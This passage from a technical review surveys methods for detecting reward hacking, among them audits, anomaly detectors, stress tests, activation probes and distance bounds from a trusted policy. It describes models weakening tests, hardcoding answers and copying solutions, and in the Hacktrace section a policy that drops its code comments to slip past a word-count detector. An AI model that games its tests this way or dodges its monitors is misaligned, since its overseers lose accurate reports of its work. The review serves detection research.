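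The conditions were favourable because the audits were always right, the researchers had planted an easy hack, and the model had already learned to solve the task. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had less success when they audited a random third of accepted responses to LeetCode programming problems and penalised the hacks they found. At the end of training, 46% to 56% of responses were still hacks, compared with 53% without audits. The same penalty almost eliminated hacking when they started with the prompts that had the fewest accepted responses, because GRPO rewards an undetected hack most on those prompts. Random audits reduced hacking to below 4% when Li and colleagues gave the audited responses extra weight to make up for the unaudited ones. They also tested the original correction by Moya and colleagues, which ruined the policy within one step when they trained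 all of a model's parameters.

Testing a reward may take far fewer labels than repairing a policy, because one accepted response that is certainly wrong proves the verifier is flawed. Before reinforcement learning, 56% of accepted responses in the digit task were hacks, so five random audits would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% had been hacks, it would have taken about 300 audits to have a 95% chance.

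### What each family of detectors adds

In the digit task, the record includes the prompt, which contains the table. Anyone who understands the prompt can work out the right answer and see that a copied hint is wrong. The proof still holds, because such a reader also knows that a correct answer is one that follows the table, and that fact isn't in the record. The third premise treats prompts and responses as mere strings and allows a labelling under which only the copied hint is correct.

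This result shows that behavioural detectors depend on assumptions beyond the reward, and the training record isn't enough to tell whether those assumptions are true. It doesn't show that the detectors fail, since Moya and colleagues state that a monitor may succeed on a particular task and that knowledge of what the task requires can rule out the labellings used in their proof.

Anomaly detectors assume that hacks differ from honest work in some recognisable way. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a method that computes a gradient for each response and groups responses with similar gradients. The training record could supply everything needed for this grouping, but someone then has to inspect a few responses from each group to decide which groups are hacks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*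 (2026) also uses information from outside the record, in this case a set of good responses checked against a separate measure of success. The environment in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) contains deliberately planted loopholes, and its software flags their use. This detection is exact for those loopholes but covers no others.

In addition to the training record, distance-based detectors use the knowledge that some trusted policy already behaves acceptably. Moya and colleagues show that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a new policy and the trusted one is K, their probabilities of hacking differ by at most √(K/2). This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If K is 0.02 and the trusted policy hacks 1% of the time, the new policy hacks at most 11% of the time. Without a figure for the trusted policy, the bound can't be used to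 estimate how often the new one hacks. Distance also doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration. If the new policy has become more accurate than the trusted one, a penalty that pulls it back makes it less accurate.

Held-out checks add results from a different test to the training record. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) covers tasks in which a model should infer a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Some models instead list the direction of each train, and the ordinary verifier accepts the list. A second check, which applies the same answer to a logically equivalent version of the task, accepts a genuine rule but rejects the list. This check relies on the outside knowledge that a correct answer should hold in every equivalent version.

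If neither test ever rejects a correct response, an accepted response that fails the held-out check is certainly a hack. Responses that pass both tests may still be hacks, because the two tests together form one stricter verifier, and the same proof applies to it. Held-out checks can also be wrong. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the larger suite in the main experiment and confirmed that only 47.6% were wrong.

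### From verifiers to reward programs

Real verifiers sometimes reject correct responses, as in the contest problems with faulty tests that Gabor and colleagues found. Allowing for this adds possible labellings without removing the ones used in the proof, so the impossibility result still holds, but the case for audits becomes weaker. If the verifier accepts every correct response, fewer hacks at the same acceptance rate must mean more correct responses. But if it rejects some, the total number of correct responses can fall while hacks become rarer, because the policy may stop producing correct responses that the verifier rejects.

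The proof also assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout training. If engineers add tests halfway through, a response that used to pass may fail, and the record will show the change. The new information in the record comes from the people who wrote the new tests. The assumption holds within each of Eureka's training runs because the reward program changes only between runs. Those changes draw on the fitness function F, which is outside information.

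Moya and colleagues prove their result only for verdicts of 0 or 1, whereas a reward program like Eureka's returns a number at every step. Extending the result to such programs is a small inference, because the step-by-step argument still works as long as training uses only the program's output. Suppose two designers, one who wants fast traffic and one who wants short commutes, both train on average speed in the highway simulator with the same random numbers. Both end up with a car parked on the ramp and identical records, but only the designer who wants short commutes has a hack. Someone reading the reward program can't tell whether there is a hack either, unless they know what the designer wanted.

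An older theorem about numerical rewards supports the same conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that observe a possibly corrupted version of a true reward between 0 and 1. Every true reward has a mirror image that replaces each value r with 1 − r, and some form of corruption makes the two look the same to the agent. A policy that earns 7 points in ten steps under one of them earns 3 under the other. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. If every true reward and every form of corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

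This theorem concerns how well an agent can perform, not what a monitor can detect, so it supports the extension but does not prove it. Everitt and colleagues' positive results also rely on outside knowledge. They all assume that the observed reward is known to be correct in some states and is corrupt in only a limited number of the others.

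## Anomalous behaviour in outputs, trajectories and internal signals

Once in use, an anomaly detector needs neither a trusted policy nor a check of whether the task succeeded. Hacks can differ from legitimate work in the output, the sequence of actions or the model's internal computation. What counts as anomalous depends on the examples the detector learned from, so the source of those examples matters as much as the signal it monitors.

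### Anomalies and hacks

An anomaly is behaviour that is rare relative to some reference. We can measure this rarity using features φ of a run, such as a car's average speed and its time at rest. If p is the distribution of those features in a collection of reference runs, the anomaly score of a run x is −log p(φ(x)), which is high when its features are rare. The run is an anomaly at the 5% level if at most 5% of the reference runs score at least as high.

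This definition doesn't involve the true reward, so an anomaly detector can miss hacks and flag policies that aren't hacking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone trains 100 large networks on average speed in the highway simulator, and 90 park the car on the ramp while ten merge acceptably. A detector that uses these runs as its reference and flags the rarest 10% will flag the ten acceptable policies and none of the hacks, for an AUROC of 0%. If its reference were instead a set of small networks that all merge, it would flag the 90 policies that park, but it would also flag a new policy that shortened everyone's commute by an unusual manoeuvre. Such a reference amounts to a trusted policy, which Pan and colleagues' anomaly-detection benchmark, Polynomaly, supplies.

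*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) examines 50 false alarms and 50 misses by a set of detectors for reinforcement learning. New but legitimate strategies caused 42% of the false alarms. In one case, a detector flagged a simulated two-legged runner as abnormal for trying to move backwards early in training, but the attempt eventually led to a 12% gain in energy efficiency. Among the misses, 22% were hacks that developed too slowly for any short stretch of training to stand out from the one before.

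A fixed threshold can also miss many hacks when hacks are common. Experts judged 21.3% of the episodes in that study to be hacks. A detector that flags the strangest 10% of such episodes can catch at most 47% of the hacks, even if every flag is correct.

### How the Evaluator Stress Test works

The Evaluator Stress Test, which gives the paper by Akter and colleagues its title, replaces rarity with a more specific symptom. It changes features that should not affect the score and measures whether the score moves. For a language model graded by another model, called the judge, the procedure is as follows:

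1. The judge gives the output y a score J(y).
2. The test produces five versions of y with the same meaning but a different format, for instance with paragraphs turned into bullet points or headings removed. The average fall in score is Δ_format.
3. It produces five more versions that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract the key information. The average fall in score is Δ_content.
4. Automatic audits check that each version still means roughly the same as the original.
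5. The test computes G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and flags the output if G exceeds a threshold. The threshold is 0.6, chosen using outputs that people had labelled.

In one example, the judge gave a clear summary 8.1 out of 10 and human raters gave it 7.9. Δ_format was 0.08 and Δ_content was 0.15, so G was about 0.35 and the summary passed. A repetitive answer full of headings and bullet points got 8.2 from the judge but only 5.1 from human raters. Its Δ_format was 0.31 and its Δ_content was −0.12, so G was about 1.6. Akter and colleagues state that G always lies between 0 and 1, but it falls outside that range when a change of wording raises the score. If Δ_format had been 0.10 in the second example, G would have been about −5 and the answer would have passed.

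They also offer a theorem that a high G guarantees the judge overrates the output. With a threshold of 0.6, the judge's score should exceed the true score H by at least 1.5 times Δ_content, minus an allowance for audit errors. However, the proof works only if the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted version, and this isn't among the stated assumptions. Suppose an answer deserves 8 and gets 8, but the judge gives the same answer only 5 as plain text, and Δ_content is 1. Then G is 0.75 and, by the theorem, the judge overrates the answer by at least 1.5 points, although the score of 8 is correct.

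In this counterexample the output is honest and the judge is faulty. Such a judge will probably also rank a slightly worse answer with headings above the good one in plain text, which makes it a misspecified reward. A test of a reward can therefore use sensitivity to irrelevant features as evidence, even if the policy has not exploited it. Someone still has to decide which features are irrelevant, and that isn't always obvious. Detection was harder for instruction following than for summaries because headings can improve an answer.

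In reinforcement learning, the test is supposed to vary the simulator's physics, its boundaries or the noise in the agent's observations. Like running the policy in a corrected simulator, this can reveal that a high reward depends on a bug. It might have exposed the stationary plane in Riverraid, but probably not the car parked on the highway ramp, because the other cars go faster when that car stays off the highway under almost any plausible physics.

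### What the precision and recall figures measure

Akter and colleagues report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for detecting reward hacking in reinforcement learning. They trained agents with five algorithms in 15 environments: five Atari games, four physics simulations, three grid mazes and three custom tests. Experts annotated 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes, and the precision and recall are based on those. These figures imply that the detectors missed about 18% of hacks and raised a false alarm on roughly 6% of episodes without hacking.

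The paper attributes these results to the stress test, but its appendices describe a combination of six other detectors. None of them changes the simulator and measures the effect on the reward.

| Detector | What it looks for | Uses the true reward | AUROC for its kind of hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Unusual ratio of proxy reward to true reward | Yes | 84.7% |
| Proxy optimisation | Falling correlation between proxy and true reward | Yes | 82.1% |
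| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the code that computes the reward | No | 83.4% |
| Objective misalignment | Improbable sequences of three actions | No | 79.8% |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the usual range | No | 78.5% |
| Reward tampering | Odd statistics in the reward signal, such as sudden jumps | No | 76.3% |

An earlier version of the paper reports the same precision and recall, and the same results for removing each of the six detectors, but presents the six detectors combined as the method. These figures are therefore not evidence for the stress test, which has no measured detection rate in reinforcement learning.

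They are also weak evidence for anomaly detection in general because the first two detectors in the table use the true reward. Someone with a newly generated reward doesn't have the true reward, and could check for hacking directly if they did. These two detectors cover the kinds of hack that made up 71% of all cases. Removing either lowers the F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any of the other four lowers it by at most 0.013. Akter and colleagues do not report the score with both removed.

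The three standard anomaly detectors that Akter and colleagues used for comparison come closer to the conditions of a real test. The best was a neural network trained to reconstruct honest episodes, which flags episodes that it reconstructs badly. Its precision was 72.4% and its recall was 67.1%, so it missed about a third of the hacks, even though experts had picked out the honest episodes for its training. When Akter and colleagues fitted their detectors on one type of environment and tested them on another, F1 scores fell from around 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.72.

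Anomaly detection can still work well on a conspicuous hack. In a well-known case, an agent playing Tetris learned to pause the game indefinitely to avoid losing. The detector for improbable action sequences flagged this with a confidence of 0.91, because pauses are rare in normal play.

Akter and colleagues included the stress test in their experiments with language models. They trained models of two sizes on four tasks, including summarisation and long answers with citations, and people annotated 1,200 outputs. The abstract reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%, but these are for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for the whole set. Even these figures are for three detectors combined, one of which tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. Removing the stress test lowers the combined F-1 score from 0.734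 to 0.694, so the test contributes to the performance but doesn't account for most of it.

Used alone, the stress test caught 76% of hacks that depended on format, but only 14% of confidently stated falsehoods, 12% of answers that flattered the user's opinion and 18% of fabricated citations. A fabricated citation fools the judge equally well in a paragraph or a bullet point. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of each of the last three types, but it needs people to score outputs.

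### Trajectories as points on a sphere

A detector can learn to recognise hacks from labelled examples, without anyone specifying a symptom. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) do this in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, using runs from Terminal-Wrench, a benchmark in which language-model agents solve command-line tasks. Each run has three yes-or-no labels, and the cleaned data contain four combinations of them.

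| Type of run | Runs | Rewarded | Hack | Told to hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 2,386 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest success despite the instruction to hack | 1,164 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failure despite the instruction to hack | 1,212 | No | No | Yes |
| Honest success without such an instruction | 2,352 | Yes | No | No |

A small neural network of about 14 million parameters reads a run, including the task, the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output. It converts the run into 128 numbers that define a point on a sphere of radius 1. Training pulls the distance between two points towards 2/3 of the number of labels on which the runs differ. A hack and an honest success by an agent told to hack differ on one label, so they should end up 2/3 apart. A hack and an honest success by an agent not told to hack differ on two, so the target is 4/3. A linear classifier, called a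 probe, then estimates the probability of a hack from the 128 numbers.

On 690 runs from tasks not used in training, the probe had an AUROC of 94.7% and a recall of 83.0% at a 5% false alarm rate. Belenky and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge a subset of 442 runs that excluded the honest runs by agents told to hack. The judge had an AUROC of 95.1% and a recall of 71.3% at the same false alarm rate, compared with 96.5% and 90.6% for the probe. By a rough estimate, the probe costs one ten-thousandth as much per run as the judge.

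Most of this performance depends on the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed it, leaving only the commands and their output, AUROC fell to 62.1% and recall to 8.5%. A new network trained without the reasoning did better, with an AUROC of 76.3% and recall of 22.8%. It detected hacks in which the agent searched for hidden answers or for the files that check its work, but missed hacks that used ordinary commands for listing and reading files, which agents also use when they are not hacking.

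The written reasoning may help because the probe has learned to recognise the style of rewritten messages rather than signs of hacking. The agents in all 2,386 hacks had been explicitly told to hack, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to that instruction. The description of the data mentions no such rewriting for the honest runs. Belenky and colleagues don't test whether the probe relies on this difference. They did have another model paraphrase the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral language. The probe still flagged 23 of them, but its average estimated probability of a hack fell from 0.89 to 0.62, which could happen whether it was detecting hacking or the rewriter's style.

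The data also contain no hacks that an agent chose without being told to. A policy trained on a flawed reward may never write that it is looking for a shortcut, so the results without the written reasoning are probably a better guide to such a policy than the headline figure.

### Attempted and successful shortcuts in Hacktrace

A language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, at each layer for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. A detector can look for signs of hacking in these activations without relying on what the model writes about its intentions.

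In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model had up to three turns to solve a programming-contest problem. In one setting it could edit the visible tests, and in the other it could only read them. The prompt told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the read-only setting the prompt explicitly allowed printing the expected answers. Twelve hidden tests per problem checked whether a solution worked. The data set has 173,561 runs.

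Each run has two labels. The first marks an attempt, where the final files contain a shortcut such as weakened tests or hardcoded answers. The second marks a successful exploit, which requires an attempt, a pass on the visible tests and a failure on the hidden ones. GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs from their final files and test results. The remaining 36,661 runs had failed the visible tests without changing them, and a rule labelled these honest. A human annotator, helped by a language model, checked 305 runs and agreed with 97% of the labels.

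The choice of label has a large effect when the model can edit the tests, which is the setting for the results below. The first detector uses activations from while the model writes the files, and the second uses activations from running the finished files through the model again.

| Detector | Label used in training | AUROC for attempts | AUROC for successful exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during writing | Attempt | 98.1% | 72.1% |
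| Activations during writing | Successful exploit | 65.0% | 96.8% |
| Activations from a second reading | Attempt | 99.8% | 81.9% |
| Activations from a second reading | Successful exploit | 13.3% | 92.7% |

An AUROC of 13.3% means that the detector usually gives an attempted shortcut a lower score than an honest run. The likely cause is that only 294 of the 11,003 attempts in this part of the training data succeeded. Labelling runs by success makes the other 97% negative examples, so the detector learns to associate signs of tampering with honest runs. This matters for testing rewards because a failed attempt shows that the policy is pursuing a shortcut, which might succeed after a little more training.

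The activation detector scores every token using two of the model's layers and averages the eight highest scores. Its AUROC over both settings is 98.7%. Jiang and colleagues compare only runs on the same problem and then average over 239 problems, so the detector can't gain by recognising problems that often lead to cheating. Their main figure, 99.7%, comes from combining several activation detectors with 22 simple features of the finished code and tests, such as the number of test cases removed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the combination caught 99% of the shortcuts.

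Those 22 features alone reach 98.5%, so the activations add little once the files are complete. Activations are more useful for detecting reward hacking while the model is still writing. Halfway through the last turn, the activation detector had an AUROC of 91.7%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the detectors with prompts that no longer encouraged cheating. In the read-only setting, only 37 of 4,000 runs contained shortcuts. With a threshold that had given 1% false alarms in the main test, the activation detector caught 73% of these runs and flagged about 0.1% of the honest ones. Where the model could edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 19.5% of runs, and the detector caught 82% of those with 3% false alarms.

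Because the labels describe the final files, Hacktrace has not been trained to detect hacks that leave no trace in them. The most common hack in the audit by Luo and colleagues was copying a correct solution from a project's version history. An agent that did this would submit clean code and an unchanged test file, so GPT-5.4 would presumably label the run honest, and the detector would learn to do the same.

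### Results as the policy changes

A detector fitted to one policy may stop working as training changes that policy. Jiang and colleagues examined this by making the detector's score part of the reward. A solution's reward was 1 if it passed the visible tests and 0 if it failed, minus λψ, where ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Without a penalty, 85% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on new problems were shortcuts. With λ = 10, the share fell to 1.5%, and honest passes rose from 8% to 31% of all attempts. In longer training, the share of shortcuts was 0.8% after 260 to 360 steps. In a slightly different training set-up, with λ = 0.5 and an earlier version of the detector, shortcuts made up 81% of passes, compared with 82% without the detector. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes the tests earns at least 0.5 even if the detector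 is certain it is a shortcut. This is more than an honest failure earns, so an accurate detector can still have no effect on what the policy learns.

The type of signal also matters. Jiang and colleagues trained one policy against a detector that counts words and word pairs in the finished files. By step 240, the detector's AUROC on the policy's own passing solutions had fallen from 96% to 14%, and 46% of the passes were shortcuts. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its shortcut code, and the detector scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below one half. An activation detector not used in this training still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. A penalty based on the 22 simple file features also remained effective for 240 steps, so activations were not the only robust signal. Training against a detector can produce much harder cases than these, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test deliberate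 attacks.

GPT-5.4 measured cheating during training and had also supplied the labels for the detector. A shortcut that GPT-5.4 doesn't recognise would count as an honest pass. With a strong penalty, only about 16% to 17% of attempts were judged honest and also passed the hidden tests, and close to half of the passes judged honest failed a hidden test. Many of these failures were probably ordinary bugs, but the figures don't separate bugs from shortcuts that both GPT-5.4 and the detector missed.

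### Gradients and reasoning effort

Labels can also come from which model wrote the output. According to Jiang and colleagues, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model to hack and another as a control, then labelled each output by its version. This avoids judging individual outputs, but a detector can do well by telling the two models apart without recognising hacking, and an honest answer from the hacking version gets labelled as hacking.

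The gradient fingerprints mentioned earlier, by Songtao Wang and colleagues, need far fewer labels because a person inspects only a few responses from each group with similar gradients. Two responses can reach the same answer and earn the same reward but have different gradients when one works through the problem and the other takes a shortcut.

Grouping can miss a hack that is too rare, or too similar to honest work, to form its own group. If a group of 100 responses contains ten hacks and someone inspects five responses at random, there is a 58% chance that all five are honest and the whole group passes. If every response is a hack, grouping has the same limitation as other anomaly detectors because there is no honest group to compare with, although an inspector who understands the task would still notice.

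*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures reasoning effort with a test called TRACE. According to Jiang and colleagues, TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning, forces the model to answer and checks how much reward it can obtain. The digit task of Moya and colleagues shows why this could work. A model that copies the flawed hint can pass the verifier almost immediately, whereas one that performs the replacements must work through them first. If the reward is already high after a small part of the reasoning, the rest probably contributed little to the answer.

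The reward in this test comes from the same verifier that the policy may be exploiting, so the signal can be computed without labelled hacks, but interpreting it requires some idea of how much reasoning an honest solution needs. A capable model may answer an easy question correctly at once, which would look like a shortcut. The signal is also likely to miss a hack that takes real work. If an agent has to deduce the test cases from error messages and then write a program that handles only those cases, cutting its reasoning short lowers the reward just as it would for an honest solution.

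## Distance from a trusted policy

A distance-based detector measures how far a new policy departs from a trusted one that people have already checked. Pan and colleagues proposed this method in 2022 with their benchmark, Polynomaly.

### How Polynomaly compares two policies

The detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one and gives the unknown policy a single score:

1. It runs the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for a traffic task and 32 times for the epidemic task. A traffic run lasts 270 steps and an epidemic run 200.
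2. At every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the epidemic, it records how likely the unknown policy is to take each action in the current state. Call this distribution P.
3. It gives the same state to the trusted policy and records that policy's distribution, Q.
4. It computes the distance between P and Q.
5. It takes the mean of these distances, or their range (the largest minus the smallest), as the anomaly score.

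During the test, the trusted policy supplies the actions it would have chosen in the states that the unknown policy reached, but it never controls the simulator.

Pan and colleagues tried two distances. With M = ½(P + Q) and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they are

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Hellinger(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²,

where the sum runs over the actions a. (Most textbooks reserve the name Hellinger distance for the square root of the second formula.)

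Suppose a merging car can only brake or accelerate. In some state the unknown policy brakes with probability 0.9, so P = (0.9, 0.1), while the trusted policy chooses each action with probability 0.5, so Q = (0.5, 0.5). Their average is M = (0.7, 0.3). The divergence of P from M is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116, and the divergence of Q from M is about 0.087. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two, about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which two policies reach when they have no action in common. The Hellinger formula gives about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

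### Results on five tasks

The benchmark has five tasks with between 10 and 23 policies each. Pan and colleagues scored three detectors on all of them.

| Task | Policies | Problematic | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Highway merge, wrong scope | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
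| Highway merge, average speed for commute time | 23 | 7 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

On the epidemic task, the mean Jensen–Shannon divergence did slightly worse than guessing, while the range of Hellinger distances did very well, flagging all six problematic policies with one false alarm at its best threshold. Pan and colleagues conclude that different detectors suit different tasks and that better ones should be possible.

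The samples are too small to support much more than that. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so 45.2% and 88.1% correspond to 19 and 37 correctly ranked pairs. Of the 15 results, only the 88.1% differs from chance at the 5% level in a standard two-sided rank test, and with 15 results one such success could easily be luck. The F-1 scores look better than they are. On the first task, none of the three detectors scored above 0.824, which is also the score for flagging every policy, because seven of the ten were problematic.

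A tester with a new reward would also not know which detector to choose. Pan and colleagues could compare the detectors only because they had labelled the policies using the true reward.

### Means, ranges and saturated distances

A brief hack can have little effect on the mean distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an epidemic policy is at a distance of 0.01 from the trusted policy on 196 of 200 days, but does something completely different on the other four, at a distance of 0.60. Its mean distance is about 0.02. A policy that doesn't hack but differs by 0.04 every day has a higher mean, so a detector that uses the mean ranks it as more suspicious. A detector that uses the range, the largest distance minus the smallest, ranks the hack as more suspicious, because its range is 0.59 and the other policy's is 0.

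This may be why the range did better on the epidemic task, where the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones and may have agreed with them on most other days. The range has the opposite weakness, since a policy that differs from the trusted one by 0.60 at every step has a range of 0. An honest policy can also score badly on the range because of a single odd decision.

The highway results are more troubling because a car that stops on the ramp is obviously not merging, yet both means were close to chance on the average-speed proxy. Pan and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason is that these distances have a maximum. Policies for continuous actions usually draw each action from a normal distribution. If two policies choose accelerations with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, and their averages differ by 0.5, the Hellinger formula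 already gives 0.96. A difference of 3 gives 1.00. A slightly different driving style then scores almost as high as stopping on the ramp.

The trusted policy for this proxy may have made things worse. It was a network with one hidden layer of four units, and a more capable network that merges well might act differently from it at nearly every step.

### Who vets the trusted policy

Pan and colleagues define the trusted policy as one that humans have verified to earn an acceptable, though not maximal, reward. They used small or medium-sized networks because these had done reasonably well on the true reward without hacking. For a new task, someone has to find or train such a policy and check its behavior. Even a small network trained on the generated reward needs this check, because some flaws are easy for small networks to exploit, and the detector would then compare other policies with one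 that hacks.

However, the trusted policy needs to be vetted only once per task. Eureka writes up to 400 reward programs for a task, and every policy trained on them could be compared with the same trusted policy.

There appear to be no published scores on Polynomaly for later detectors. But *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as a search for anomalies, though it studies coding agents and drops the trusted policy. The researchers give a language model a cluster of runs, ask it to pick out the hacks, and vary the share of honest runs in the cluster. The method needs no vetted policy, but like other anomaly detectors, it is weak when every run is a hack.

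### Similar actions, different states

Polynomaly compares what two policies would do in the same state. It doesn't measure how often each policy reaches that state, and small differences in action can add up and lead the policies to very different states.

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. The policy reads the patient's blood glucose and sets the insulin dose. The true reward measures the patient's health, and the proxy puts too much weight on reducing insulin costs. (Pan and colleagues had used the same simulator with cost as the true reward and health as the proxy.) At any given moment, one policy trained on the proxy was only a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin, but over time the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. A detector that compares the two policies' doses at the same glucose reading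 would find little difference.

Suppose a policy makes a decision every five minutes, as in this simulator, and each time has a 1% chance of doing something irreversible that the trusted policy never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at each decision is about 0.003 nats, half a percent of the maximum, but the chance that the policy does the irreversible thing at least once in a day's 288 decisions is 94%.

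The occupancy measure records states as well as actions, so it captures this kind of drift. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a distance between occupancy measures can provide guarantees about the true reward, while almost no distance between action distributions can do so in general. The distinction doesn't matter for a chatbot that answers one prompt and stops, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, but it does matter for language-model agents that work over many turns.

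### A bound from proxy gain and divergence

The guarantee uses the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measure μ of the new policy π and that of the base policy:

D = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1,

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. To get a sense of the scale, imagine a new policy that restricts itself to part of what the base policy does and keeps the proportions within that part. If the base policy spends half of its time on that part, D is 1. If it spends a fifth, D is 4, and if it spends 1%, D is 99. Doing something that the base policy never does makes D infinite.

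Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits, and let r be the correlation between the two rewards there. Returns are averages per step, with later steps discounted. The proxy gain is g = (J̃(π) − J̃(π_base)) / σ̃. If r is positive, then

(J(π) − J(π_base)) / σ ≥ (1/r) [g − √((1 − r²)D)].

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. Subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of this remainder by at most √((1 − r²)D). Any proxy gain beyond that amount must come from a change in the true reward.

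If r = 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, a divergence of D = 1 gives a bound of (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5, so the true reward has risen by at least half a standard deviation. With D = 4, the bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound reaches zero at D ≈ 2.8, and above that it no longer guarantees an improvement.

The first case is the most favourable possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show that a policy's divergence D from the trusted policy is at least g², where g is its gain on the proxy in standard deviations. A gain of one standard deviation therefore requires a divergence of at least 1.

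### Results in prevention

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the divergence can be used to prevent hacking during training, rather than detect it afterwards. They trained policies on the proxy reward minus a penalty for distance from the base policy, then measured the true reward. To estimate a divergence between occupancy measures, they trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The better the network can tell them apart, the larger the divergence.

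The figures below are medians over five runs, in thousands, and higher is better.

| Policy | True reward, traffic | True reward, glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Chi-squared penalty on action distributions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy of states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

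In the glucose task, the penalty on action distributions prevented the disaster but didn't improve on the base policy. The penalty on occupancy achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the traffic task, both penalties worked, with little difference between them. A variant that compared states but not actions did worse there than the penalty on action distributions, with a median of −2.18.

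Each figure is for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. Identifying that strength required the true reward, though their occupancy penalties did well over a wider range of strengths than their penalties on actions.

A chi-squared penalty discourages behaviour that is rare under the base policy much more strongly than a Kullback–Leibler penalty does. If a policy spends 10% of its time on something that the base policy does 0.01% of the time, this adds about 0.7 to the Kullback–Leibler divergence but 100 to the chi-squared divergence. In these experiments, the chi-squared penalty usually did as well as the Kullback–Leibler penalty or better. For detection, its sensitivity to rare behaviour could be a drawback, because a few hundred recorded steps of the base policy might not contain that behaviour at all, so the estimate of D could be far off.

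### The bound as a detector

Laidlaw and colleagues don't test the bound as a detector, but their work suggests that use. The detector would measure g and D and raise an alarm when D exceeds g²/(1 − r²), because the bound then no longer guarantees an improvement. It would flag the car stopped on the ramp, because human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely and D would be very large.

The robust version by Liu and colleagues clarifies what such an alarm would mean. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy and find the one under which the new policy does worst. The change in true reward, in standard deviations, is then

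r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(D − g²).

This is the exact worst case, so it gives a stronger guarantee wherever the two formulas differ. In the example above, it guarantees a rise of 0.8 instead of 0.5 when D is 1. But both formulas change sign at the same divergence, so a detector that only checks whether improvement is certain would give the same results with either. The policy beats the base policy under every true reward with this correlation below that divergence, while at least one such reward makes the policy a hack above it. An alarm therefore means only that the data can't rule out a hack.

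The detector also needs r, which nobody can compute without the true reward. The threshold depends heavily on r. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, where D is at least 1 whatever the value of r, the thresholds are as follows.

| Correlation r | Largest divergence that still guarantees no loss |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

When the correlation is weak, the test flags nearly every policy that gains on the proxy. If the tester assumes a correlation of 0.95 and the real value is 0.5, the test could miss many hacks. The correlation may vary widely among rewards written by a language model, as it did between Eureka's rewards and human-written ones, so a single assumed value of r would not suit them all.

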